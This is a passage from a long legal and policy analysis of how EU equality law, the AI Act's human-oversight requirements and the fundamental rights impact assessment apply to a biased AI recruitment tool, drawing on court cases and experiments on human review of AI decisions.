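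Clearer cases involve much larger differences. According to *Role of statistics and other data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, the courts have set no strict threshold. It cites an opinion by Advocate General Léger, who noted that the Court had inferred discrimination where 89% of those affected were women. He thought 60% would probably not be enough. In 2024, the Court considered a case about German part-time workers who received overtime bonuses only once they exceeded full-time hours. The test was whether the rule disadvantaged a "significantly higher percentage" of women than men, according to Grant Thornton's *Equal treatment for men and women in employment and occupation*. The law firm FGVW reports that the German court then found indirect discrimination, and that women made up more than 90% of the affected part-timers.

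By these standards, the recruitment tool is a borderline case. It rejects 76% of women and 70% of men, which is not a striking difference. If equal numbers of men and women apply, women make up only 52% of the people it rejects. But women's chances of an interview are a fifth lower than men's (24% against 30%). A claimant would emphasise the interview rates and point out that the gap persists year after year, while the employer would emphasise the rejection rates. If the gap is statistically significant, it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a court must still decide whether it is a particular disadvantage.

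Under the equality directives, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But Ringelheim, in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings*, observes that discrimination often leaves no material traces and that the person accused often holds any documents. Beale gives the example of a train company that requires drivers to work flexible shifts. A driver who claims that this disadvantages women would normally need to know what proportion of the workforce can comply, and the company may never have collected that information.

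A rejected applicant has an even weaker position. The Court held in *Meister* (2012) that she has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Court of Justice of the European Union on discrimination interpretation*, though, a refusal to give her any information at all may count as evidence against the employer. *Danfoss* (1989) may help her more. The Danish company's pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell why some earned more than others. The Court held that once a woman had shown that average pay differed between men and women across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Lousada Arochena's *Proving Discrimination in Community Law* discusses the role of statistical evidence in such cases. An applicant could make a similar argument about an opaque ranking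 tool, but she would first need the averages for men and women.

Claimants do not always have to explain why a disparity exists. In *Essop* (2017, UK National Archives), ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a promotion test at lower rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court, applying legislation that implemented EU equality law, held that the claimants did not need to know the reason. This helps claims about AI systems whose scores no one can fully explain, but it makes the statistics even more important.

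### Why override and stop do not repair a disparity

Suppose someone at the company has combined the caseloads and told the recruiter about the gap. Under Article 14(4)(d), the recruiter can override a ranking. Moving one rejected woman onto the shortlist for every 100 who apply would raise the women's rate from 24% to 25%. To match the men's rate, the recruiter would have to add about 52 of the 654 women the tool rejected, out of 860 who applied. But the recruiter cannot tell from the statistics which 52 the tool underrated. The tool will also rank the next applicants, so the recruiter would have to keep making these corrections indefinitely.

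The recruiter might try to correct the gap by favouring women. Suppose a man scores 72 and a woman 71, and the recruiter gives her the last place because she is a woman. *Essop* describes direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "because of a particular protected characteristic". The man would have a strong claim, and in principle an employer cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that it had a good aim.

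EU law allows some positive action, but within narrow limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave priority to equally qualified women in areas where they were underrepresented. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because that rule required the employer to consider each male candidate's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates of the underrepresented sex. An individual recruiter who adjusts scores without such a rule has a much weaker legal case.

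For women as a group, the recruiter is only restoring the places they would have had with a fair tool, not favouring them. But the recruiter has no evidence that this particular woman deserved more than 71 points. It would be better to reassess all borderline applications, from men and women alike, against the requirements of the job and without looking at the score. This is lawful, although nobody can say in advance how much of the gap it will close.

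Stopping the tool under Article 14(4)(e) ends the disparity it causes for future applicants, but it does not reverse the rejections of women who have already applied. The employer still has to select applicants in some other way, perhaps with recruiters whose decisions are no fairer. An employer that switches off its ranking tool has no safe state as clear as the known safe pressure that a gas network operator can aim for after switching to manual control.

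A lasting fix usually requires changing the tool. *It's complicated (2025)* explains that the Act's rules on data require providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them. The provider can retrain the system or remove a criterion for everyone, without adjusting anyone's score because of their sex. A recruiter normally has no access to the model and can at most ask for the change.

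### When a single case gives the reason away

Sometimes one application is enough to make a recruiter suspect discrimination. Suppose the tool explains its scores, and the recruiter reads that an applicant lost five points for a 14-month career break. Her CV shows that she was on parental leave. A recruiter who knows that more women than men take long parental leave, and that the tool probably treats all such breaks the same way, can see the problem without data on 860 applicants of each sex.

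The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 2019 case, which Genicot reports in *Court specifies procedures for calculating severance pay and reclassification of an employee*. The case concerned French rules that put an employee on part-time parental leave at a disadvantage when she lost her job. Because considerably more women than men choose such leave, the Court found that the rules infringed the principle of equal pay. A court would still have to examine whether the employer can justify the ranking tool's deduction, but the recruiter has good grounds to report it.

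The recruiter can also correct this case without favouring women by restoring the five points to everyone who lost them because of parental leave, including men. The correction then depends on the reason for the deduction, not on the applicant's sex. Reporting the deduction is even more useful. The report may oblige the employer to suspend the tool and notify the provider under Article 26(5). The provider can then remove the criterion for all its customers, which may help thousands of applicants whom the recruiter will never see.

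Recruiters who know the law can recognise other suspect reasons. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU extends protection against indirect discrimination to parents* reports on a September 2025 judgment about an Italian station operator who asked for fixed working hours to look after her severely disabled son. The Court held that protection against indirect disability discrimination extends to parents in her position. If a tool deducts points for limited availability and the cover letter mentions a disabled child, a recruiter who knows this judgment has reason to question the deduction, while others will probably regard availability as an ordinary job requirement.

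Whether the recruiter can notice the problem depends on what the provider's interface shows. If it shows only the final score, or describes the parental leave as "limited recent experience", the recruiter has to read the CV closely to connect the score to the leave. If the tool combines hundreds of weak signals, each worth a fraction of a point, there may be no single suspect reason to find, even though the gap between men and women can be just as large.

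## What experiments show about people checking unfair AI outputs

A recruiter who reads that an applicant lost five points for parental leave still has to recognise the deduction as suspect and decide whether to act. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) separate these two steps using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect physical signals such as faint tones. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

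### Hits, misses and false alarms

Flagging an unfair output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Flagging a fair output is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection. Sensitivity is an overseer's ability to tell unfair outputs from fair ones. The response threshold is how much evidence the overseer needs before flagging an output. A recruiter who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms without getting better at recognising unfairness.

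*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formulas for sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the share of unfair outputs the overseer flags, F is the share of fair outputs they flag, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. An overseer who flags at random has a d′ of zero. A positive c means the overseer is cautious about flagging.

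Suppose that 5% of a tool's outputs are unfair, and that the overseer flags 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, the overseer flags 30 of the 50 unfair ones and 190 of the 950 fair ones. The share of flags that are right is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 30/220 ≈ 14%

About six out of seven of this overseer's flags are mistaken, and 20 unfair outputs still go unflagged. The overseer's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.1. The table shows how the results change if the same person uses a different threshold for flagging, and what a more sensitive person could achieve.

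| Overseer | Unfair outputs flagged (of 50) | Fair outputs flagged (of 950) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.1, high threshold | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| d′ = 1.1, as in the example | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| d′ = 1.1, low threshold | 45 | 545 | 8% |
| d′ = 2.0, high threshold | 32 | 50 | 39% |

Telling recruiters to be more suspicious leads them to catch 15 more unfair outputs but also to question 355 more fair ones (the change from the second row to the third). They need better evidence or more skill to get the better result in the last row.

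The best threshold depends on how common unfairness is and how much each mistake matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* expresses it as a ratio:

β* = [Pr(fair) / Pr(unfair)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

The overseer should flag an output once the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from an unfair output as from a fair one. If 5% of outputs are unfair, the first fraction (fair outputs divided by unfair ones) is 19. The overseer in the example flags at a ratio of about 1.4, which is the best choice only if getting an unfair output right matters about 14 times as much as getting a fair one right. Article 14 doesn't set a figure for this relative importance, and an employer that wants to fill vacancies quickly would probably choose a lower one than a rejected applicant would.

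### Why unfairness is harder to score

To count hits, a researcher has to know which outputs are unfair, and as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, that requires choosing a standard of fairness. Inaccuracy is often simpler to establish, since the researcher can check the income the system used against a payslip. Suppose the recruiter flags the deduction for parental leave. This is a false alarm if fairness means treating identical CVs identically, because a man who took the same leave would lose the same five points. But under a standard of indirect discrimination it is a hit, unless the employer can justify the criterion.

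In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) invented a company where an employee deserved a pay rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. Participants practised this rule until they had predicted 18 out of 20 consecutive decisions correctly. They then looked at 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each shown with the employee's name and portrait, and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. In the first study, which had 247 participants, the panel refused a rise to half of the women who deserved one and granted one to half of the men who did not.

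People made the decisions in these studies, but judging them closely resembles reviewing an AI ranking. In the first three of the five studies, the harm done by a decision had a large effect on participants' threshold for flagging it as unjust, but only a small one on their ability to tell unjust decisions from just ones. In a pilot study, participants flagged refusals more readily than rises. They were also more inclined to flag refusals for women and rises for men, the pattern of discrimination most people expect, whether or not the decision was unjust. A recruiter who expects a tool to disadvantage women may therefore catch more of its wrongful rejections of women, but also question more of its correct ones and overlook some wrongly rejected men.

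The third study shows that one case can prove little about discrimination. The panel wrongly refused a rise to 24 women and 24 men, so gender made no difference to its decisions. A participant who flagged one of these refusals still scored a hit. The task measures whether people notice that a decision departs from merit, which is usually all a reviewer can establish from a single file.

### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

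The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment on human oversight of AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, as does a shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

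The researchers began with 528 members of the public, who played the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, whose inputs included gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI that used only age, education, income and an interview score. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

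Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the chosen person did more sums or repaid more of the loan. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The interface showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so a user of the generic AI could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

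The warning had no measurable effect on how much the professionals followed the advice. Those using the generic AI followed its advice as often as those using the fair AI, and rated the AI equally fair. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the advantage for women. According to the conference paper, the generic AI reversed it, so that the professionals discriminated against women. This reversal is less certain for the whole sample, because in the longer report's detailed results the disadvantage for men shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. The generic AI also led the professionals to choose fewer Italians.

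A weak influence can produce such effects because it always favours the same group. Suppose a tool favours the man in every mixed pair, and reviewers who would otherwise choose evenly now pick him 55% of the time. Women then get 45% of the places, so their chances are 18% lower than men's. A reviewer who disagrees with the tool in almost half the cases would be unlikely to feel that they were following it.

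The professionals also had their own preferences. German participants continued to favour Germans when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. Article 14(4)(b) addresses the risk that overseers rely too much on a system, but these overseers often ignored the fair AI and applied their own biases. The applicants they hired solved about 60 sums on average, no better than applicants picked at random. The average would have been 61 if they had followed the fair AI and 65 if they had followed the generic AI.

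In this experiment, "fair" means only that the system did not use gender or nationality as inputs. The researchers removed both after software that corrects for bias failed to give satisfactory results for the two together. Age and income remained, and either could act as a proxy. The tasks were also artificial, since adding up numbers for five minutes is unlike most jobs. But the participants were professionals with a financial reason to choose well, which makes the study more relevant to Article 14 than most.

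Thirteen participants later gave interviews. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

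### Following biased hiring recommendations

Reviewers followed the AI's recommendations much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 online participants to screen CVs for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. After one round without AI, the participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models.

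Since there were four qualified applicants for three places, every valid shortlist had either two White men or two men from the other group. For high-status jobs, White applicants were in the majority 49% of the time, both without AI and with neutral recommendations. This rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured White applicants and to 90% when it recommended only them. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only the other group.

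The 90% is the share of shortlists with a White majority, not the share of White applicants who got an interview. At that level, about 95% of White applicants and 55% of the others receive an interview. With moderate bias, the rates are about 88% and 63%. Without AI, they are almost equal, at around 75%. The gaps with biased AI are large, although each participant changed at most one name on a list of three.

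The four applicants were about equally good, so no single shortlist was wrong. An overseer looking for a mistake in one CV would have found none, even with the most biased tool. The applicants' similarity may also explain why these participants followed the AI so much more than the European professionals did. Little besides the AI's recommendation set these applicants apart, while the European applicants also differed in education, income and other respects. The two studies measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

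Doubting the AI's recommendations did little to protect participants from their influence. Those who called the recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only applicants from the other group. Neither hiring experience nor stated beliefs about race and status noticeably changed the results. But the participants were members of an online panel, not recruiters, and most had little or no hiring experience, so the results are weak evidence about how experts would behave.

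Wilson and colleagues also had half of the participants take an implicit association test before they screened the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Participants who took it first selected applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job up to 13% more often. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect in combination with job status, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% was significant, so the trend needs to be tested again before employers rely on it. Brookings' commentary on the experiment, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address the problem.

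### An attempt to improve the interface

Software could point out bias that reviewers do not notice. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, propose a monitor that alerts the overseer to potentially unfair outputs, and expect that experienced users might learn to predict where such outputs will occur. In signal detection terms, this would raise sensitivity. Their argument does not rest on measurements of how users behave.

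Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested an interface in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions were correct about 60% of the time in all three conditions. The average gap in accuracy between Black and White candidates was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 when the chart was added. The gap between men and women shrank similarly.

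The experiment's design probably explains most of this improvement. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, split equally between the two racial groups. Gaps calculated from fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance. Someone who is right 60% of the time for both groups will show an average gap of about 27 points over four decisions per group, 19 over eight and 14 over sixteen. The gaps in the experiment are no larger than these, so people without any racial bias could have produced them. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and considered the effect of the unequal numbers non-significant. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the design explains the improvement.

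However, participants found the version with the chart less usable, scoring it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the AI alone and 76 for no AI. On average, they correctly identified the amount of bias shown in 65% of cases and its direction in 60%. A recruiter with 200 applications to read might well stop looking at such a chart.

### The child-welfare workers of Allegheny County

Older evidence from real decisions is more favourable to oversight. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on public records. A call worker then decides whether the county should investigate the family. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong data, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and compared them with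 the workers' decisions.

The workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The fault created a natural experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the study covers both automation bias and its opposite, the tendency to dismiss an algorithm.

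Cheng and colleagues (2022) then examined racial disparities in the same county, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They analysed four years of decisions and estimated that if the tool had decided alone, the shares of Black and white children whose cases went to investigation would have differed by 20%. The workers reduced that difference to 9%. In interviews, they explained that they assessed each family's situation as a whole and made allowances for the tool's limitations. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the analysis cannot establish how many children in each group needed an investigation.

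The workers in these results reduced a disparity case by case, which complicates the conclusion that an overseer cannot. They could not have measured the disparity from their own caseloads, which would have contained too few children, and researchers needed four years of records to see it. A county that relied on its workers to reduce the disparity without measuring the result could not have known whether they were narrowing or widening it.

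Other research by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) suggests why the workers did better than the participants in the hiring experiments. The workers had information that the tool lacked, such as what the caller had alleged. They also had views about what the tool could predict, and knew that its predictions did not quite match the question they had to answer. Wilson's participants had four minutes to review CVs that gave them no reason to prefer one group. The European professionals saw the same six characteristics that the generic AI used. An overseer with only the information the system used can do little more than weigh it differently.

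### Whether oversight legitimises flawed tools

Policymakers usually respond to a risky algorithm by requiring a person to check it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies, by assuming people can do it, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and for agencies and suppliers to avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

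In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* compares two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment. One applies the plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Most people would presumably trust the second hospital more, but the extra trust is justified only if the doctors catch mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues are more favourable to oversight, but they accept that counteracting AI unfairness "may be a high expectation" to place on people.

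Defenders of oversight can reply that many of these failures come from poor working conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. If they are right, better training, more time, real authority and a good interface should improve the results. Article 26 already requires deployers to provide some of these.

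The data support only part of this reply. Information about bias, which is a large part of most training, had little effect on the European professionals, and Wilson and colleagues found only a trend with the implicit association test. Sterz and colleagues also describe the benefits of training and of showing confidence scores as inconsistent. Neither hiring experiment compared different amounts of time, so they do not show whether eight minutes would have been better than four. More time seems likely to help when there is something to find, such as an unexplained career gap, and less likely to help when the applicants are equally good.

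Giving people the authority to override an AI has mixed effects. The Allegheny workers used it to correct wrong scores, but the European professionals, who could override every recommendation, used it partly to favour people from their own country. The gap between men and women disappeared only with the fair AI, so changing the tool achieved more than warning people about it. This fits Article 9, which puts design before oversight.

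Green's first objection is too broad to cover all overseers, since the Allegheny workers did some of the checking. It is much stronger for recruiters who have little time and no information of their own. The second objection depends on what organisations do with the evidence. A supplier that cites human review as a safeguard without having measured it gives buyers the false security Green describes.

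### How to test whether oversight works

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, so someone has to check whether they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training and been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a recruiter could meet every requirement and still approve every biased shortlist. The list could also grow indefinitely, with items such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. If the standards stay vague, almost any arrangement could pass, and a company could justify its own afterwards as the best possible.

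In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed problematic outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right ones. Researchers could also compare two interfaces or two ways of organising the work. Such tests give real evidence of how effective oversight is, but they need people trained in research methods, and the result for one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist and running an experiment where it gives no clear answer. The draft European standard on oversight, which has a heading on testing for automation bias, could encourage this kind of testing.

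A test of accuracy is the easier kind to build. The tester plants known errors, as in the forced-error mode for the insulin pump, and counts hits and false alarms. Even this test needs many cases, because with 20 planted errors and a true hit rate of 60%, the measured rate will often fall anywhere between about 40% and 80%. If an overseer catches all of five planted errors, the measured hit rate is 100% and the formula gives an infinite d′. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

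The share of planted errors also affects the result, because people flag more readily when they expect more unfairness. At a realistic rate of 5%, a tester who wants 20 unfair outputs has to show the overseer 400 outputs, which is a reason to plant more. In Jakob's first study, a quarter of the decisions were unjust. If the overseer from the first example knew that a quarter of the outputs were unfair and followed the formula for β*, they would flag 97% of the unfair outputs and 80% of the fair ones, with the same sensitivity and the same view of how bad each kind of mistake is. A provider that reported the 97% would greatly overstate the share of unfair outputs the same person catches at work.

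To test the protection of rights in the same way, someone has to decide beforehand which outputs are unfair. Equality lawyers could do this for some cases, perhaps by preparing pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, or by scoring explanations that contain a suspect reason such as parental leave. The tester should then report the results for each group separately. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of wrongful rejections of women but only 50% of wrongful rejections of men, because they expect bias against women. With equal numbers of each, the overall hit rate is 60%, which hides the fact that the overseer is much less likely to catch a wrongful rejection of a man.

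To find out whether oversight changes a disparity, a tester has to compare outcomes. Planted cases are not enough, because an overseer might catch many individual errors and still favour one group. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, some professionals decided alone and others decided with different kinds of AI. An employer could similarly assign a large set of past applications at random to recruiters with and without the ranking tool, then compare the shortlisting rates of men and women. It could also include the tool's own choices in the comparison to see whether the recruiters narrow or widen the gap.

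Neither test can show whether a remaining difference is lawful. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of fairness violation. An experiment can still measure the effect of oversight under a stated definition of fairness, which a checklist cannot do. The provider would have to run it before sale, probably with reviewers hired for the purpose. These reviewers may know more about discrimination than the employer's own recruiters, have more time for each file, and see different applicants. The employer would therefore need to repeat the test with its own staff before relying on the result.

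## The fundamental rights impact assessment

An employer must look at its own applicants and procedures to find out how its recruiters and a ranking tool work together. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to do part of this work before they first use a high-risk system. In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the deployer sets out whom its use of the system will affect, what harm could result and how it will respond. Unlike the provider's risk management, which covers the system in general, a FRIA covers one organisation's use of it.

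The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this duty. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* explains that it originated in the European Parliament. Parliament's version of June 2023 applied to almost all deployers of Annex III systems, including private employers. A deployer that could not find a way to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from using the system. Larger deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible. The final Act applies the duty to fewer deployers and contains neither of these rules.

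### Who must carry out an assessment

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the amended article, sets out who must carry out the assessment. Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must assess any Annex III system they use, except those used in critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only if they use AI to evaluate people's creditworthiness (point 5(b) of Annex III) or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance (point 5(c)).

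A city council that buys the ranking tool must therefore carry out a FRIA, but a private company that buys it for the same kind of job does not have to. The tool can disadvantage women equally in both places. A privately run football stadium that compares spectators' faces with a list of banned fans does not need a FRIA either, unless it provides a public service. Nor do motor insurers. Banks that use AI only to detect fraud are also exempt, because point 5(b) excludes fraud detection.

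Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. The duty depends on the kind of organisation that deploys the system. On this wording, a private hospital that treats public patients would have to assess a tool it uses to hire nurses, although hiring is not itself a public service. It would not have to assess its AI insulin pumps, because Article 27 covers only Annex III systems.

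The exception for critical infrastructure fits the idea that a failure in a gas or water network is mainly a safety problem. But an AI system that manages such infrastructure could also affect equality. If it controlled which districts lose power first in a shortage, it might repeatedly cut off poorer ones, and nobody would have to examine that in a FRIA.

When a bank buys credit scores from an agency that runs the scoring system, the agency is probably the deployer and must therefore carry out the assessment. But the agency may not know whether the bank refuses everyone below a certain score or asks a loan officer to review those cases. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of knowledge in *SCHUFA* by treating the score itself as a decision, but Article 27 contains no comparable solution.

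### The six elements

Article 27(1) lists what the assessment must contain:

- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period and frequency of use;
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom this use is likely to affect "in the specific context";
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information the provider supplies under Article 13;
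- (e) how the deployer will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Element (c) matters most for discrimination because it requires the deployer to name the affected groups, whereas Article 14 never mentions groups. Under element (d), the deployer must also say how they could be harmed. To complete these two elements properly, a city council using a recruitment tool has to consider, for example, how the tool treats people who have worked part-time, not just describe how a recruiter reviews individual applications.

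The list is less demanding about solutions. Element (f) covers what the deployer will do after a risk materialises, such as compensating people or switching off the system. Human oversight, in element (e), is the only listed measure that can clearly prevent harm. Deployers may add other measures, and careful ones will, but the article's structure encourages them to present oversight as their main protection against every risk they have found.

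Article 27 also does not require the deployer to connect elements (d) and (e). A council could write that the tool may disadvantage women and that a trained recruiter will review every ranking. Both statements could be true even if the recruiter has no way of seeing the disadvantage. The council may simply copy the description of oversight from the provider's instructions.

### First use, later changes and notification

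The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. If it later considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date, it must update the information. Article 27 sets no date for a regular review, so updating depends largely on whether the deployer notices a change. A bank that extends a scoring system from car loans to mortgages will know that its process has changed, but it may not notice that a new housing development has brought many more young applicants unless it monitors who applies.

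In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. This saves work when several small councils use the same tool in the same way. But the provider's assessment cannot contain much about the deployer's context, which is why a separate FRIA is needed. The article does not define "similar", but the deployer should at least check that the affected groups, the role of the overseer and the consequences of a bad score are the same.

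The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit a completed template. The authority does not have to approve the results, and the deployer does not have to wait for a reply. The deployer may be exempt from notification where an authority has allowed the use of a system without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life.

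Public authorities must also register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. For police and migration authorities, that part of the database is not public. A bank does not have to register its use, so rejected borrowers will normally not see even a summary of its assessment.

Article 99(4) sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaches of certain provisions, including the deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA duty under Article 27. The penalty for a bank that never carries out a FRIA is therefore uncertain and will depend on the rules each member state adopts.

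### The overlap with data protection

Many of these deployers must already carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before any processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, and expressly includes extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that scores loan applicants will need both assessments.

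A DPIA must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, whereas Article 27 does not require the FRIA to consider whether the bank needs the system at all. But the FRIA must describe affected groups and human oversight, which Article 35 does not mention. Both assessments concern people's rights in general, so a thorough DPIA could cover discrimination too. But a DPIA may easily focus on security, retention periods and the legal basis for using data, particularly if only the data protection team works on it.

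The Omnibus changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the earlier wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* still shows, the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA where the DPIA already met one of the obligations. The new paragraph 4, published by the European Union, lets the deployer cross-reference the DPIA or copy its relevant parts into the FRIA. The new paragraph 5 requires the official template to allow for this. The Omnibus did not change the first three paragraphs, so the duty to carry out a FRIA, the list of its elements and the notification requirement remain.

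A deployer may refer to the DPIA only for obligations that the DPIA "already" meets, so cross-references should not legally narrow the assessment. If the DPIA does not cover how the system scores women, a reference to it does not satisfy element (d). In practice, cross-references could still narrow the assessment, as critics fear, because an official who receives a FRIA full of them has to open a second document to find out whether the analysis exists, and the deployer only has to notify the results and submit the completed template.

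A combined document could avoid this. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, runs to 64 pages, which a small council might find discouraging. But the organisation describes the project, the AI system and the parties involved only once, and then determines separately whether it needs a DPIA and a FRIA. The data protection part includes a heading on the opinion of data subjects.

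### The Commission's draft template

Article 27(5) gives the task of writing the official questionnaire to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and helps implement the Act. The AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the office wrote the draft with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). The questions follow the order of the elements in Article 27(1). Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

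An accompanying draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers need a FRIA, when they must carry it out and how the duty relates to the provider's duties. It could settle some of the doubtful cases above, such as when a private company provides a public service.

The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, and gave them until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many apply, it may select cases to balance uses, countries, and types and sizes of deployer. The trial is a sensible addition to the consultation, since people may not notice that a question is impossible to answer until they have to answer it.

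A template that follows Article 27(1) closely may cover risks and oversight in separate parts, so a deployer could complete both without saying whether the overseer could detect any of the risks. It would help to also ask deployers, for each risk, what information the overseer will see that shows the harm is occurring. A council that uses the ranking tool could not answer "the applicant's file" for a gap between men and women, because a single file cannot show a difference between groups. The AI Office can add this question without going beyond the Act, since a description of how oversight works in practice should include what the overseer is able to notice.

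### Rating each right separately

Article 27 does not explain how to judge the size of a risk. Alessandro Mantelero, the law professor who wrote the 2024 article on the FRIA's origins, has developed a method for this. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method to EU-funded research projects. The note contains questionnaires for researchers and for the experts who review their projects, a long annex of possible effects on rights, and a case study. It describes the method as aligned with the AI Act. Although the Commission published the note, the legal notice in it states that it is not official EU guidance, so a bank that follows it must still complete the official template.

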